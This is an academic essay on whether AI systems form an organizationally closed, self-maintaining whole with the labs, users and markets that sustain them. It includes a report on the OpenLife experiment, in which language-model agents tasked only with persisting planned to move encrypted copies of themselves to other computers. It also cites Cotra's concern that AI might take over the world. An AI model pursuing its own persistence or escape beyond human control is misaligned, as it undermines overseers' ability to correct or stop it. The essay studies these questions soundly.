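Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a self-sustaining network of habits could ground agency, even if the agent manufactures nothing. Someone who takes an evening walk strengthens the habit each time, and the habit fades if the walks stop. Habits can also support one another, as when walking helps a person sleep and sleeping well makes the next walk easier. These habits can sustain themselves even though the walker did not build the pavement. By the same reasoning, AI agents might form a self-sustaining network of routines on chips that other people supply, just as a cell can be closed even though it did not make the glass dish it lives in.

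The best candidate is the loop between an agent's behaviour and its notes. A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so developers give an agent text files that describe what it has done, how it should act and sometimes who it is. The files guide the session, and during the session the agent revises the files. Its routines thus maintain the notes that lead it to repeat the routines. Several agents can extend the loop by reading and correcting one another's notes. (Whether so small a loop meets the formal definition of closure depends on how strictly one applies it.)

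This network differs from human habits in two ways. A walker's habits change the brain that produces them, whereas an agent's notes do not change its weights. The notes are also less precarious, because an unused file stays on the disk for as long as someone maintains the disk, while an unused habit fades. If developers write software that deletes unused notes, the agent does have to keep using a routine to preserve it. It is debatable whether this counts as precariousness, since the developers added the deletion and could switch it off.

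Some researchers look for closure inside the model itself. Vieira and Gabora, in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (2026), borrow a mathematical model of chemical networks that sustain themselves. The model starts from "food", meaning whatever the surroundings provide. A set of reactions is self-sustaining if it meets two conditions:

- The set can make all its ingredients, starting from the food.
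- For every reaction there is a catalyst, which is either food or a product of the set.

They treat a language model's prompts and training data as food, its internal representations as products, and its operations on those representations as reactions. When a model learns a new task from a few examples in a prompt, they suggest, a network of this kind forms for that task and disappears when the prompt changes. They conclude that current AI systems have this kind of organisation only in a limited, task-bound form, without persistent closure.

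This is a theoretical interpretation of how language models work, and its test is lenient. The test allows a catalyst to come from the food, so a cell that gets its ribosomes from a technician could pass, although that cell fails the test of closure of constraints. Even so, Vieira and Gabora find that the organisation does not last. Written memory might make it last, since it survives from one prompt to the next.

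### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct attempt to build agents that work to keep themselves going. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and gave them no task except to persist. The agents sami and uro used Anthropic's Claude, liv and ne used Google's Gemini, one called me used OpenAI's GPT, and nyx used a smaller model that ran locally.

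The agents had websites, social media accounts and a shared chat server. Software activated each agent on a schedule and gave it files, which it could rewrite, stating its policy and identity. Other processes recorded the agent's experiences as a network of statements, strengthened or removed links between them, and suggested changes to the files. After ten weeks, the main part of sami's network had 2,690 statements and other items, with 10,210 links between them.

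Every call to a model cost money, and Masumori and colleagues counted an empty budget as death. They meant this to give the agents a standard of their own, because spending too much would end them. Early on, software woke one agent every five minutes at a few cents per call, and most of the daily budget was spent on waking up only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its identity file as a message to the next "self" that would wake up and read it. Later the researchers let the agents set the interval themselves, so that their own decisions affected how long their money lasted.

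The agents did not come close to paying for themselves. They began with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Even if all six agents shared that allowance, it had come to more than $500 by mid-June. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, the first money that any of the agents earned on its own initiative.

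People also did a great deal of other work:

| What the agents needed | What AI agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Earned $5 | Provided the first $600 and then $15 a day |
| Memory | Rewrote their policy and identity files | Designed the memory software and changed it during the run |
| Waking schedule | Later chose their own intervals | Chose the first interval and lengthened it |
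| Accounts | Used them to post, publish and sell | Created them |
| Software | Asked for changes and built some missing tools | Repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for |
| Models and hardware | Nothing | Trained the models and supplied the computers |

A seventh agent, kei, made some of the software changes under human oversight. Kei was not one of the agents that had to persist, but its work shows that one AI system can do part of the maintenance for others.

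Some of the agents' behaviour looks like mutual support. After liv ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job site, the group passed the warning on. They also designed a system in which agents sign records of one another's memory, so that each can show it is still the same agent. Under a related plan, the group would confirm that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent moved to another computer, which somebody would still have to run.

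The agents also became more active and more distinct. Masumori and colleagues studied about 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of model output. Spontaneous messages, which they defined as those sent when no one had posted in the previous 15 minutes, grew from a small share of messages to a large majority. The content of the work the agents did on their own was nearly indistinguishable from one agent to another in early April but clearly different by mid-May, although they continued to sound alike in chat.

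These results do not show what caused the changes. In late April, the researchers replaced an instruction not to pursue self-preservation with a description of the agents as artificial life. They also merged each agent's separate chat sessions into one continuous record. Spontaneous activity rose steeply afterwards. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which activity emerged on its own and which the new wording encouraged, and that the agents could find out about the project and its aims. A "spontaneous" message might also follow a scheduled wake-up that the software triggered. The agents ran on different models, which may account for some of the differences between them.

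There was no control group of otherwise identical agents that did not face the threat of an empty budget, so we can't tell whether that threat mattered. To test whether the agents' habits form a network, researchers would have to interfere with the notes, as in the fifth step of López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure. If they deleted the notes behind one routine and the agents' other routines restored it, that would be good evidence that the habits maintain one another. If the routine vanished, or the model's training was enough to bring it back without any notes, that would be evidence against the idea.

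OpenLife shows that agents can keep revising the notes that guide them for weeks, even though the model itself retains no memory of earlier sessions. This gives some support to the idea of closure through habits, but none to the idea that the agents were closed in any wider sense, and Masumori and colleagues expressly claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis". The agents' precariousness came partly from a rule in an accounting program, which the researchers changed when the money ran short.

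Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to earn money to phone verification and other online checks that assume a human user, and to the agents being worse at finding useful problems than at solving problems that people gave them. Better models and websites that admit agents might change both. If so, agents could pay for their own computing, though they would still depend on others to build and repair the computers.

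### AI's share of its own development

AI systems may take over building their successors more easily than repairing hardware, since they already do a growing share of the programming. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote at the start of 2026 that AI companies were trying hard to automate as much of their own research and development as they could. She thinks there will probably be a period when AI systems do most of the research and many robots are at work, but it is unclear whether the few remaining people could be replaced. If the companies succeed, arguments that assume people's role in designing AI is fixed will fail.

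If AI systems did all of a developer's research and wrote all of its code, they would maintain much of what López-Díaz and Gershenson would call their interpreter, because models would direct the training of the models that replace them. That would be an important change for the closure of the AI collective. But the argument from physical maintenance would still hold, because people would make the chips and keep the power on, and the collective would be unable to survive a failed power station.

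### Self-sufficient AI

In the same post, Cotra proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that includes physical infrastructure. Such a population is a set of AI systems, with supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Unlike closure, the milestone requires growth as well as upkeep. Cotra accepts that the systems might at first fit more copies onto their existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power sources. To continue for centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their own industry.

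Ability alone would not be enough. If AI systems could run power plants but people still ran them all, the systems might not get robots into place before the grid failed. This fits the closure test, which concerns what actually maintains what. Cotra thinks the gap between ability and use would be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

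In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never exist.

They disagree most about robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She suspects that poor control software, more than their bodies, keeps these robots from being very useful yet. If so, progress in AI would make existing robots useful, and one could forecast the number of robots from production trends, as people do for solar panels and batteries.

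Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor would not be worth using. Once a good prototype exists, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable and reliable robots. He has seen simpler machines take longer than people expected, including delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company that makes them has grown, but the robots still have not spread everywhere.

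Lee's other main argument concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip factories have a strong incentive to train AI systems on such knowledge before any disaster, because it would relieve a shortage of chips. Cotra adds that the systems may become good enough at learning to work out what is missing by trial and error.

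Both replies are plausible for chip factories, where the profits are large, but as the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, points out, they are less convincing for the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, just as general-purpose language models took over many kinds of writing and coding at about the same time. So they still disagree about whether such robots are near. Cotra also thinks advanced AI might avoid the problem by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that this could happen but thinks it might take decades.

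The two agree that weaker milestones would come first. Lee can imagine AI systems making all of a society's important decisions and directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people, though he hopes people would refuse. Such AI systems would have enormous power, but they would not be closed without the people, because they would still depend on them for physical upkeep. Cotra likewise warns that AI systems might take over the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

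Cotra and Lee broadly agree about which signs to watch. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands, how many humanoid robots companies produce, and the progress of the AI that controls them. Lee would also track the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. He regards humanoid robots as an early warning. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought mostly specialised machines, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people doing the rest. Cotra would count any kind of automation, as long as it spread through the industries that AI needs.

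She would most like to see a detailed map of those industries that shows how many people it takes to keep the current AI population running, and how that number changes. She guesses that it is tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. He argues that the remaining few per cent of each job adds up because it is spread across so many places. For example, if AI systems need a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

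## The objection that the larger whole is not closed either

If today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running, it is natural to count those people as part of the system. The larger system is then closed only if something in it also maintains those people, but neither developers nor markets raised the engineers and buyers they depend on.

### People or positions

Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, counts a thing as a functional component of a system only if it actively contributes to the system's existence and depends on the system for its own. An engineer at an AI company contributes to the company's existence but does not owe her own existence to it, since parents and schools raised and educated her before the company hired her.

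The best reply is that the component is the post, not the person who holds it. The post of an engineer who approves training runs, for example, consists of a salary in the budget, a place in the chain of command, some passwords, and an understanding among colleagues about what its holder decides. It fits the definition of a constraint because it changes how a training run goes and is the same after the run as before. It also wears out as people resign, budgets lapse, and colleagues forget who was responsible for what. The company maintains it by paying, hiring and training people.

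A paying subscriber is a role in the same sense. The company spends the money, but the account and the payment instruction that bring it in each month remain. These also decay, because bank cards expire and customers switch to rivals, and the company renews them with reminders, support staff and better models.

Treating roles rather than people as a company's parts explains how the company can outlast everyone who founded it, much as a cell outlasts its enzymes. It also means that the company sets its own boundary, because its contracts and payroll, rather than an outside observer, determine who is on the staff. People remain independent of the systems they take part in. If a woman is an engineer at one developer, a subscriber to another and a mother of two, the two companies and her family each include only one of her roles.

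But a vacant post repairs nothing. Unlike an enzyme, which does its own channelling, a post needs someone to fill it, and the engineer who does so brings skills that the company mostly did not produce. Nor can a defender treat her as a kind of food, because a training run leaves her much as she was, whereas a cell uses up sugar. She is therefore a constraint in her own right, and she comes from outside, like the ribosomes that the technician injected into the cell.

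Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, the engineer can depend on her company even if it did not produce her. The company only has to maintain some feature that she needs to do the job. Companies give engineers knowledge of their own code, access to their machines, and a reason to come to work. In chip-making, where much of the knowledge is unwritten, the employer also produces a good part of the skill. So perhaps the component is the person as equipped for the job and kept in it by the company. This dependence is weaker than a ribosome's, because she would keep most of what makes her useful if the company ceased to exist.

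A description in terms of roles also leaves out who fills them. If an AI agent took over approving training runs, the description would stay the same. Yet how much an AI collective still needs people depends on whether people or AI agents fill the roles.

### Societies and autopoiesis

The cyberneticist Stafford Beer claimed in the 1970s that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic. Varela disagreed in his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, arguing that autopoiesis concerns the production of components inside a boundary in space. A society has no boundary like a cell's membrane, and he thought it far-fetched to describe social interactions as the production of components. He held that Beer and others had confused autopoiesis with autonomy, a broader notion that he defined through organizational closure. His objection therefore applies to calling a company autopoietic, but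 not to calling it organizationally closed.

Maturana and Varela gave a different reason for caution in *The Tree of Knowledge*, their 1987 book for general readers. They argued that cells have little independence and exist for the sake of the organism, whereas a human society exists for the sake of its members, who have much more. A company could still be closed if this is right, because closure concerns what maintains what, not who benefits. But it is a good reason not to treat the needs of the whole as the needs of the people in it.

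The sociologist Niklas Luhmann kept the word "autopoiesis" but changed what the system's components are. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, explain that for Luhmann a society consists of communications, each of which leads to others. Communication would be impossible without minds, but he treats them as part of society's environment, so a society can count as autopoietic even though it does not produce people. Maturana objected that communications produce nothing unless living people do the communicating.

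Luhmann's answer also creates a serious problem for the argument about AI. On Zönnchen and colleagues' account, technology lies outside society as well. They call a data centre or a running neural network allopoietic, meaning that others construct it and it cannot reproduce its own components. The closed system would then be a network of messages that excludes both the engineers and the machines, so it would not be the sociotechnical whole. They also cite other theorists who treat technology as a closed system in its own right, including two who see ChatGPT as a self-producing subsystem of it. But that system exists alongside society and does not contain people either.

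### Part or surroundings

Dependence alone cannot make one thing part of another, since a cow depends on the grass it eats but is not part of it. Requiring the dependence to be mutual hardly helps, because the grass also depends on the cow, whose dung feeds it.

According to Bich, the problem comes from confusing a system that sets its own boundary with one that is self-sufficient. Whether something that supports the system is also part of it depends on how it provides that support. Bich distinguishes several ways of providing support, and the last column of this table extends them to AI developers.

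| Relation | Biological example | Does it extend the system? | Similar case for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of materials | A host and the microbes inside it swap nutrients | No | A customer pays for answers |
| Scaffold | Catalysts that make one another sit in the pores of a rock | No | Courts enforce the developer's contracts |
| Change to another's surroundings | A beaver's dam alters the stream for other animals | No | A rival's free model pushes prices down |
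| Cross-control | Bacteria give one another enzymes | Yes | A chip designer and a developer shape each other's products |

The rock pores belong to a hypothetical stage before life. Catalysts A and B each help to make the other, so the two are closed in a basic way. But they cannot make a membrane, and they would drift apart if the pores did not hold them together. Since the catalysts have no influence on how pores form, the pores remain part of the environment, and the system is closed but fragile. A company that relies on courts it did not set up is in a similar position. Needing the courts does not stop it from being closed or make the courts part of it.

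In cross-control, one organism channels processes inside another. Bacteria in a film on a surface sometimes pass one another enzymes, or the DNA for making them, and the enzymes then control reactions inside the recipients. Soil fungi and plants go further. The fungi trade nitrogen and phosphate for carbon across a contact surface that both partners build and adjust inside the root cells. Another of Bich's examples is a parasite that cuts off the blood supply to a fish's tongue until the tongue drops off, then attaches itself to the stump and serves as the new tongue.

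By this standard, a customer who only pays for answers is part of the environment. This weakens the case for a larger whole, because the best evidence of mutual dependence was that sales pay for the engineers' jobs. But a cow's gut also supplies the cow mainly with material, and it is still part of the cow. The rest of the cow builds and repairs the gut, and would die without what the gut takes in. A model has roughly the same relation to its developer, and on that comparison the customers belong to the environment, like the grass the cow eats.

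Some outsiders have a better claim to belong to the larger whole, such as chip designers, who influence what developers make. An investor who votes on a developer's budget has more control than one who only provides money. A business customer would have a stronger claim if it rebuilt its own work around a model and its records then helped train the next one. But chip designers also work with rival developers, so if cross-control extends the boundary, the whole may include much of the industry rather than a single company.

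The tie between models and engineers would also be closer if a company let its models choose whom to hire, train new staff, or decide which teams get money. The models would then be maintaining the company's roles directly, as well as earning the money that pays for them.

On Montévil and Mossio's rule, an engineer would stop being closed when she took a job. Bich also offers a way to avoid this result. He holds that organisms keep their own closure when they help control one another's processes, and that a further level of closure may form above them. An engineer can therefore be a closed system and still work within a larger one.

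### Whether closure comes too easily

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Justin Garson (2017) makes the opposite complaint, that theories of this kind are too permissive. If he is right, showing that the AI industry is closed would prove very little.

Garson criticizes the use of closure to explain biological functions. On this view, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping keeps the body going, and the body keeps the heart going. He begins with two counterexamples that Christopher Boorse raised in 1976 against an earlier theory. In one, gas leaking from a laboratory hose knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that is not its function. In the other, obesity makes a person less active, and inactivity keeps the person obese, but nobody would say that the function of obesity is to make people inactive.

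Defenders added conditions to exclude such cases. Gerhard Schlosser requires that the system be able to keep itself going in different ways in different circumstances, and the hose has only one way. Mossio and his colleagues require different parts to make different contributions, which excludes a candle flame.

Garson's counterexample is panic disorder, which seems to meet both conditions. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, mistakes it for the start of a heart attack, and panics. Afterwards she watches her body more closely, so she notices more sensations to misread. She also avoids the posture, so she never learns that it is harmless. Vigilance, false belief and avoidance each do something different, and together they bring on further attacks. Yet psychologists regard panic disorder as a dysfunction, and nobody thinks the function of an attack is to make the next one more likely.

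An investment boom can have the same circular structure. Rising valuations attract money, the money pays for expansion, and news of the expansion raises valuations further. A critic could say that the circular financing among AI companies shows only a feedback loop of this kind.

Peter McLaughlin tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the activity benefit the system, since nothing benefits a hose. Garson objects that this relies on an unexplained idea of what is good for a system. The objection is even more serious for theories of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues want self-maintenance to explain how a system comes to have standards of its own, so they cannot assume those standards when deciding which systems count as self-maintaining.

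A better reply is that a loop can perpetuate itself without being closed. Balls on a frictionless billiard table would go on colliding forever, but the collisions would neither make nor repair the balls. Panic attacks likewise bring on more panic attacks, but they do not maintain the nerves and glands they need. Rubin and colleagues complain that people often mistake feedback loops for organizational closure. A boom also differs from the companies caught up in it, because the companies hire staff, replace chips and renew contracts.

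This reply works only if one asks what repairs each part. Defenders cannot say that panic disorder isn't closed just because it occurs inside a larger closed system, the person, since the same reasoning would rule out any company in a closed economy. They also cannot restrict the theory to whole organisms. Garson points out that they apply it to ecosystems too, and anyone who applies it to companies has already extended it beyond organisms.

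Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, thinks the exchange rests on a misunderstanding. One counterexample defeats a strict definition, but Rider holds that closure of constraints is closer to a scientific model, which simplifies on purpose. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise at once. Closure is very general, so it will fit some odd cases. Rider would judge it by whether it helps biologists build better models and experiments. In one of his examples, researchers studying breast tissue grew cells in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres, where they could change each constraint separately, beyond the range found in a body, and see how it affected the tissue's shape.

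Garson answers part of this by noting that organizational theorists have themselves rejected versions of their theory because of candle flames and hurricanes, so they can hardly refuse to discuss panic disorder, which is a real condition. But he attacks only the theory of functions, and he allows that the organizational approach might work as a theory of biological autonomy or individuality, which is closer to its use here.

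Rider's defence is more useful to a biologist than to someone trying to identify an agent. If closure is a modelling tool, calling the sociotechnical whole closed means that the model is useful for some purpose and over some period. A different purpose might favour a different boundary. But Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, regardless of which boundary an observer finds useful. So anyone who relies on Rider to answer Garson still has to show on other grounds that the system sets its own boundary.

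### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University, draws a wider boundary than anyone who argues that the AI industry is closed. He argued in 2014 that humanity and its technology form a single planetary system, the technosphere, which nobody designed and which is largely beyond human control. In *Technosphere* (2023), he counts most of the world's people among its parts, along with farm animals, soils, transistors, corporations and armies.

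Haff proposes general rules for such systems. The rule of agency is that every system has an intrinsic purpose, its own survival, though it need not be conscious. The rule of performance is that the parts act to support that purpose. The rule of provision is that the system acts to ensure that they do, by enabling, compelling or rewarding them. The rules of performance and provision together describe a whole and parts that keep each other going, which is at least close to closure.

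The objection that a company does not produce its people also does not apply to the technosphere, which maintains people as well as the jobs they fill. Haff estimated that about 10 million people lived on Earth before technology, compared with a population now approaching 10 billion, so about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to it. No AI developer grows its engineers' food or taught them to read, but the world's farms and schools do, and they are part of the technosphere.

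Haff thinks a mixture of constraints keeps people in their places. Office walls are a hard constraint, the fear of dismissal is a soft one, and enjoyment of the work is softer still. Most individuals can't change the large systems they belong to, because a system that responded to every one of them would lose its coherence. Leaders can, but they succeed by doing what the system needs to survive.

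Haff's rule of agency is too broad because it ascribes the purpose of survival to all physical systems. These would include the candle flames and hurricanes that theorists of closure have worked to exclude, so having that purpose would not distinguish the technosphere. Haff also argues that a system that did not reliably find energy would have run down before anyone could discuss it. This shows that the technosphere has found energy so far, but to show that it is closed, one would still have to trace which of its parts maintain which.

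Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) objects on political grounds that Haff, by describing labour as a kind of metabolism, presents it as natural and hides the violence and waste that go with it. The objection also applies to talk of roles. A mine needs miners, but not necessarily at their present wages, which somebody decides. Haff replies to humanitarian critics in general that physical necessity limits what their principles can achieve. That is true, but those limits may allow very different treatment of the miners.

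Even if the technosphere is closed, AI systems may not belong to the closed part of it. The technosphere provided food and schooling for billions of people before anyone built a language model. If its farms, power grids and chip factories could run just as well without AI, then AI systems would be a by-product, like the slime trail a cell leaves behind, even if the technosphere maintained them. They become part of the closed whole only as those industries come to rely on them, for instance because engineers can no longer run a power grid without software that AI systems write and repair.

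## How the answer changes with the strictness of the test

Whether AI systems are part of a closed whole or only a by-product of it depends on what sustains what, and on how much mutual support the test requires. Theorists have not settled how much to require. *Closure, causal*, an overview of the idea, finds increasing agreement that closure matters in biology but no agreement on a single definition. The worked example below shows how the answer changes with the definition. Its graph and comparison of readings are original to this reference and do not come from the literature.

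### Eight components

One example is a developer that trains its own model and sells access to it. The example has eight components: the model's weights, the prompts and code that its agents write, the hardware, the engineers, the firm, the paying users, the investors, and the suppliers of chips and power. Engineers, users and investors count only in those roles, so an engineer who retires stops being a component. Suppliers count only as far as they serve AI, for example through a production line for AI chips.

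An arrow from one component to another means that the first helps to maintain the second. Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, turn Montévil and Mossio's definition into graph theory. They draw an arrow only if the two things interact for some period and the second would not happen without the first. That test is too strict here, because a firm that lost its investors might survive at a smaller size. In this example, an arrow requires only that the second component would shrink or decay sooner without the first.

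| Component | What helps to maintain it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Agent-written code (runs part of the training that renews them); hardware (trains and stores them); engineers (choose the data and start the training) |
| Agent-written prompts and code | Weights (the model writes and corrects them); hardware (stores them); engineers (fix what the agents cannot) |
| Hardware | Suppliers (make replacement chips and power the cooling); engineers (replace failed parts) |
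| Engineers | The firm (hires, pays and trains them) |
| The firm | Engineers (do its work); users (bring in revenue); investors (cover what revenue does not) |
| Paying users | Weights (produce answers worth paying for); the firm (renews accounts and deals with complaints) |
| Investors | The firm (its growth gives them a reason to invest more) |
| Chip and power suppliers | The firm (its orders keep production lines and power contracts going) |

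Only one of these sixteen arrows leads from the weights, code or hardware back to the people. It represents the model's answers, which keep users paying. If the firm earned its money from something else and ran the model as a sideline, that arrow would hardly matter to the firm. The firm and its people would still support one another, but they would maintain the AI systems and get little in return. A second arrow may be forming as engineers come to rely on the model for their own programming.

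### Three readings

On the loose reading, each member of a group must depend on at least one member of the group and support at least one. The weights and the agent-written code already pass this test together, since the model writes the code and the code helps train the next weights. The hardware and the engineers count as outside conditions, like the glass dish that holds a cell. Brown and Vittadello prove that a closed group containing no smaller closed group is always a single cycle, and a cycle can have as few as two members.

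The loose reading admits many groups, 34 of the 255 possible combinations of the eight components. The firm and its investors pass without any AI. The weights, code, firm and investors also pass as a single group, although they are two separate pairs.

Under the middle reading, we look for the mutually sustaining set, which is the largest set in which every member supports every other, directly or through other members. Here that set contains all eight components. The firm directly supports the engineers, users, investors and suppliers, and it supports the other three through the engineers. Every other component also supports the firm, directly or indirectly. The longest route is from the suppliers, who maintain the hardware, which maintains the weights, which keep the users, who pay the firm.

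On the strict reading, every supporter of a member must also be a member. The eight seem to pass only because the graph leaves out the rest of the world. Households raise and feed the engineers, schools teach them, and states enforce the firm's contracts. Once these are in the graph, the farms and hospitals that support them must be added too, and the group grows towards something like Haff's technosphere.

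Households, schools and states would persist without AI, so they and their supporters pass the strict test without it, provided the test ignores everything outside human society. The group still passes if the AI industry is added, but the industry contributes nothing to that result. Taken literally, the strict test may exclude everything, since no society maintains the gravity that holds its air in place.

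### The lab, its users and its investors

The same three readings can be applied to smaller groups. Let the lab be the firm with its engineers, hardware, weights and agent-written code.

| Group | Loose reading | Middle reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and agent-written code | Passes | Fails: belongs to a larger set | Fails: needs hardware and engineers |
| Lab alone | Passes | Fails: the model does not support the firm | Fails: needs users, investors and suppliers |
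| Lab with users | Passes | Fails: investors and suppliers also belong | Fails: needs investors and suppliers |
| Lab with users and investors | Passes | Fails: suppliers also belong | Fails: needs suppliers |
| All eight | Passes | Passes | Fails: needs households, schools and states |

On the middle reading, the lab alone fails for a more serious reason than the two groups below it. Without users, the weights, code and hardware do nothing to sustain the firm or its engineers. With users included, all six components sustain one another, and adding investors and suppliers only enlarges a set that already sustains itself. The smallest such set containing both the model and the firm has four members. The firm pays the engineers, the engineers train the weights, the weights keep the users, and the users pay the firm.

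The thesis is that AI systems are self-maintaining only together with the labs, users and markets that sustain them. On the loose reading this is false, because the weights and code pass the test on their own. It is also false on the strict reading, because adding labs, users and markets is not enough to pass. It is true on the middle reading, but only because that reading requires the set to be the largest one. Otherwise the weights and code would also qualify on their own, since each supports the other.

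### Which reading the theorists support

The pair and the eight both satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition, so it does not distinguish between them. This holds even with the condition that a closed set cannot be split into two closed sets. The pair is the only closed group without the firm, so any split of the eight would have to separate the pair from the other six. But the hardware would then maintain nothing within the six, so the six would not be closed.

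Montévil and Mossio count only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints as closed, which favours the eight. They adopt this rule because nobody has a complete description of any organism. Without it, a biologist who had traced two mutually dependent constraints in a cell would have to call those two a closed system. Under the rule, the weights and code don't count as closed either, because they belong to a larger set. The rule also makes the verdict provisional, since a fuller map of the economy might reveal a still larger set.

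The strict reading conflicts with Montévil and Mossio's point that closure does not mean independence. Rosen's account comes closest to it. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Rosen requires an organism to make every efficient cause it needs. Montévil and Mossio describe his requirement more narrowly, as covering only the efficient causes within the system. On the narrower version, an AI developer would not have to maintain the courts, but it would still have to produce its own engineers, unless the component is the job rather than the person who holds it.

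Brown and Vittadello prefer smaller closed sets to the largest one. They call a set "strictly closed" only if it contains no smaller closed set, and they think cycles are the right thing to study. The eight are not strictly closed, because they contain several smaller cycles, including the one formed by the weights and code. Montévil and Mossio expect cycles to overlap like this in organisms, where many constraints depend on the same membrane or blood vessels.

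The middle reading has good support in Montévil and Mossio's text, but it is less clear that they would accept the result for the AI industry. They discuss a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on each other, but hunting supports the cooks only through a series of later steps. They suggest that such indirect dependence is too loose to make the group one closed system, though they leave the details for later work.

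A customer's payment likewise passes through the firm's accounts and payroll before it maintains anything. If that makes the tie too loose, the firm and its customers merely benefit each other, and the AI systems no longer help maintain the firm, since they did so only through those payments. A defender can reply that the formal definition requires only one direct supporter for each member, and the firm's engineers support it directly. The definition and the example seem to conflict on this point.

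The answer also depends on how the system is divided into components. Brown and Vittadello describe a network of three chemical reactions that has no cycle until the first and third are treated as a single process. Merging the engineers and the weights into a "research department" has a similar effect. The department does the firm's work and the firm pays the department, so the lab sustains itself without users. But in the detailed graph, that loop runs between the firm and the engineers and excludes the weights.

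Brown and Vittadello see this dependence on perspective as an advantage, because comparing two graphs of one system can show researchers what to investigate. They also propose checking that every cycle in the coarser graph corresponds to a cycle in the finer one. The research department passes this check, since its loop with the firm corresponds to the engineers' loop with the firm. The check therefore confirms that the loop is real, but not that every part of the department contributes to it.

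### Changing the example

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are published for anyone to run, and uses it on a computer at home. No firm, paying user or investor is involved. The hobbyist keeps looking after the computer and the files because she finds the model useful. On the middle reading, the weights, the computer and the hobbyist form a mutually sustaining set. The chip maker is not part of the set, because one person's purchases do not keep a factory open.

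This is a counterexample to the thesis as worded, because the set includes no lab or market. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the model needs somebody to maintain it.

The developer that trained the model is no longer needed because its work is already stored. In one of Brown and Vittadello's examples, a chemical reaction stops depending on the reaction that makes its ingredient if the system has stockpiled enough of that ingredient. Published weights are a better stockpile because using them does not deplete them. If the developer went bankrupt, the hobbyist's model would run as before, and she would notice the loss only when the model had become so outdated that she wanted a new one.

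If a developer is funded entirely by revenue, the investors and their two arrows disappear, but the other seven components still sustain one another, so closure does not require investors in general. A start-up with investors but no paying users lacks the arrow from the model to the users. It achieves closure only if the model's results are what persuade investors to keep paying.

Time scale has a larger effect than either of these changes. During a single conversation almost nothing wears out, so the arrows have no work to do. The longer one watches, the more kinds of support matter:

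| Period | What needs renewal | Which supporters matter |
|---|---|---|
| A month | Subscriptions, software, a few failed chips | Engineers, the firm, users |
| Seven years | Most of the chips and several generations of weights | Suppliers and, for many developers, investors |
| Forty years | Most of the workforce | Schools and households |

Montévil and Mossio think a description of an adult mammal has to cover timescales from a fraction of a second to a large part of the animal's life. They add that whether something counts as repaired or replaced depends on how one describes it. For example, a cell repairs its population of enzymes by replacing individual enzymes. Similarly, over seven years "the weights" must mean a developer's succession of models, because a single set of weights is unlikely to stay in service that long.

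Schools are an example of how a longer period changes the graph. Brown and Vittadello describe a tree that drops a seed, which grows only when rain comes later. The tree made the new plant possible only indirectly, because the two processes never interacted. A school that taught an engineer twenty years ago is like the tree. Over forty years, however, schools as a group keep supplying the industry with staff, so the arrow from schools to engineers is much easier to defend.

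On the middle reading, schools belong to the set only if something in it supports them in return. That is more plausible over forty years than over a month, since teachers and education ministries may come to depend on AI systems. The set therefore tends to grow as the period lengthens. A claim that the AI industry is closed is incomplete without a stated period.

Finally, suppose AI agents replace all the engineers, including the technicians, whose work they do with robots. Brown and Vittadello stress that whether one thing is necessary to another depends on the system. A cell needs ribosomes to make protein chains, but chemists can make the chains without them. Engineers are likewise necessary to today's developer but not to this one. The weights take over the engineers' arrows to the hardware and the firm, so the model now supports the firm directly as well as through the users. The mutually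 sustaining set has seven members and still includes users, investors and suppliers.

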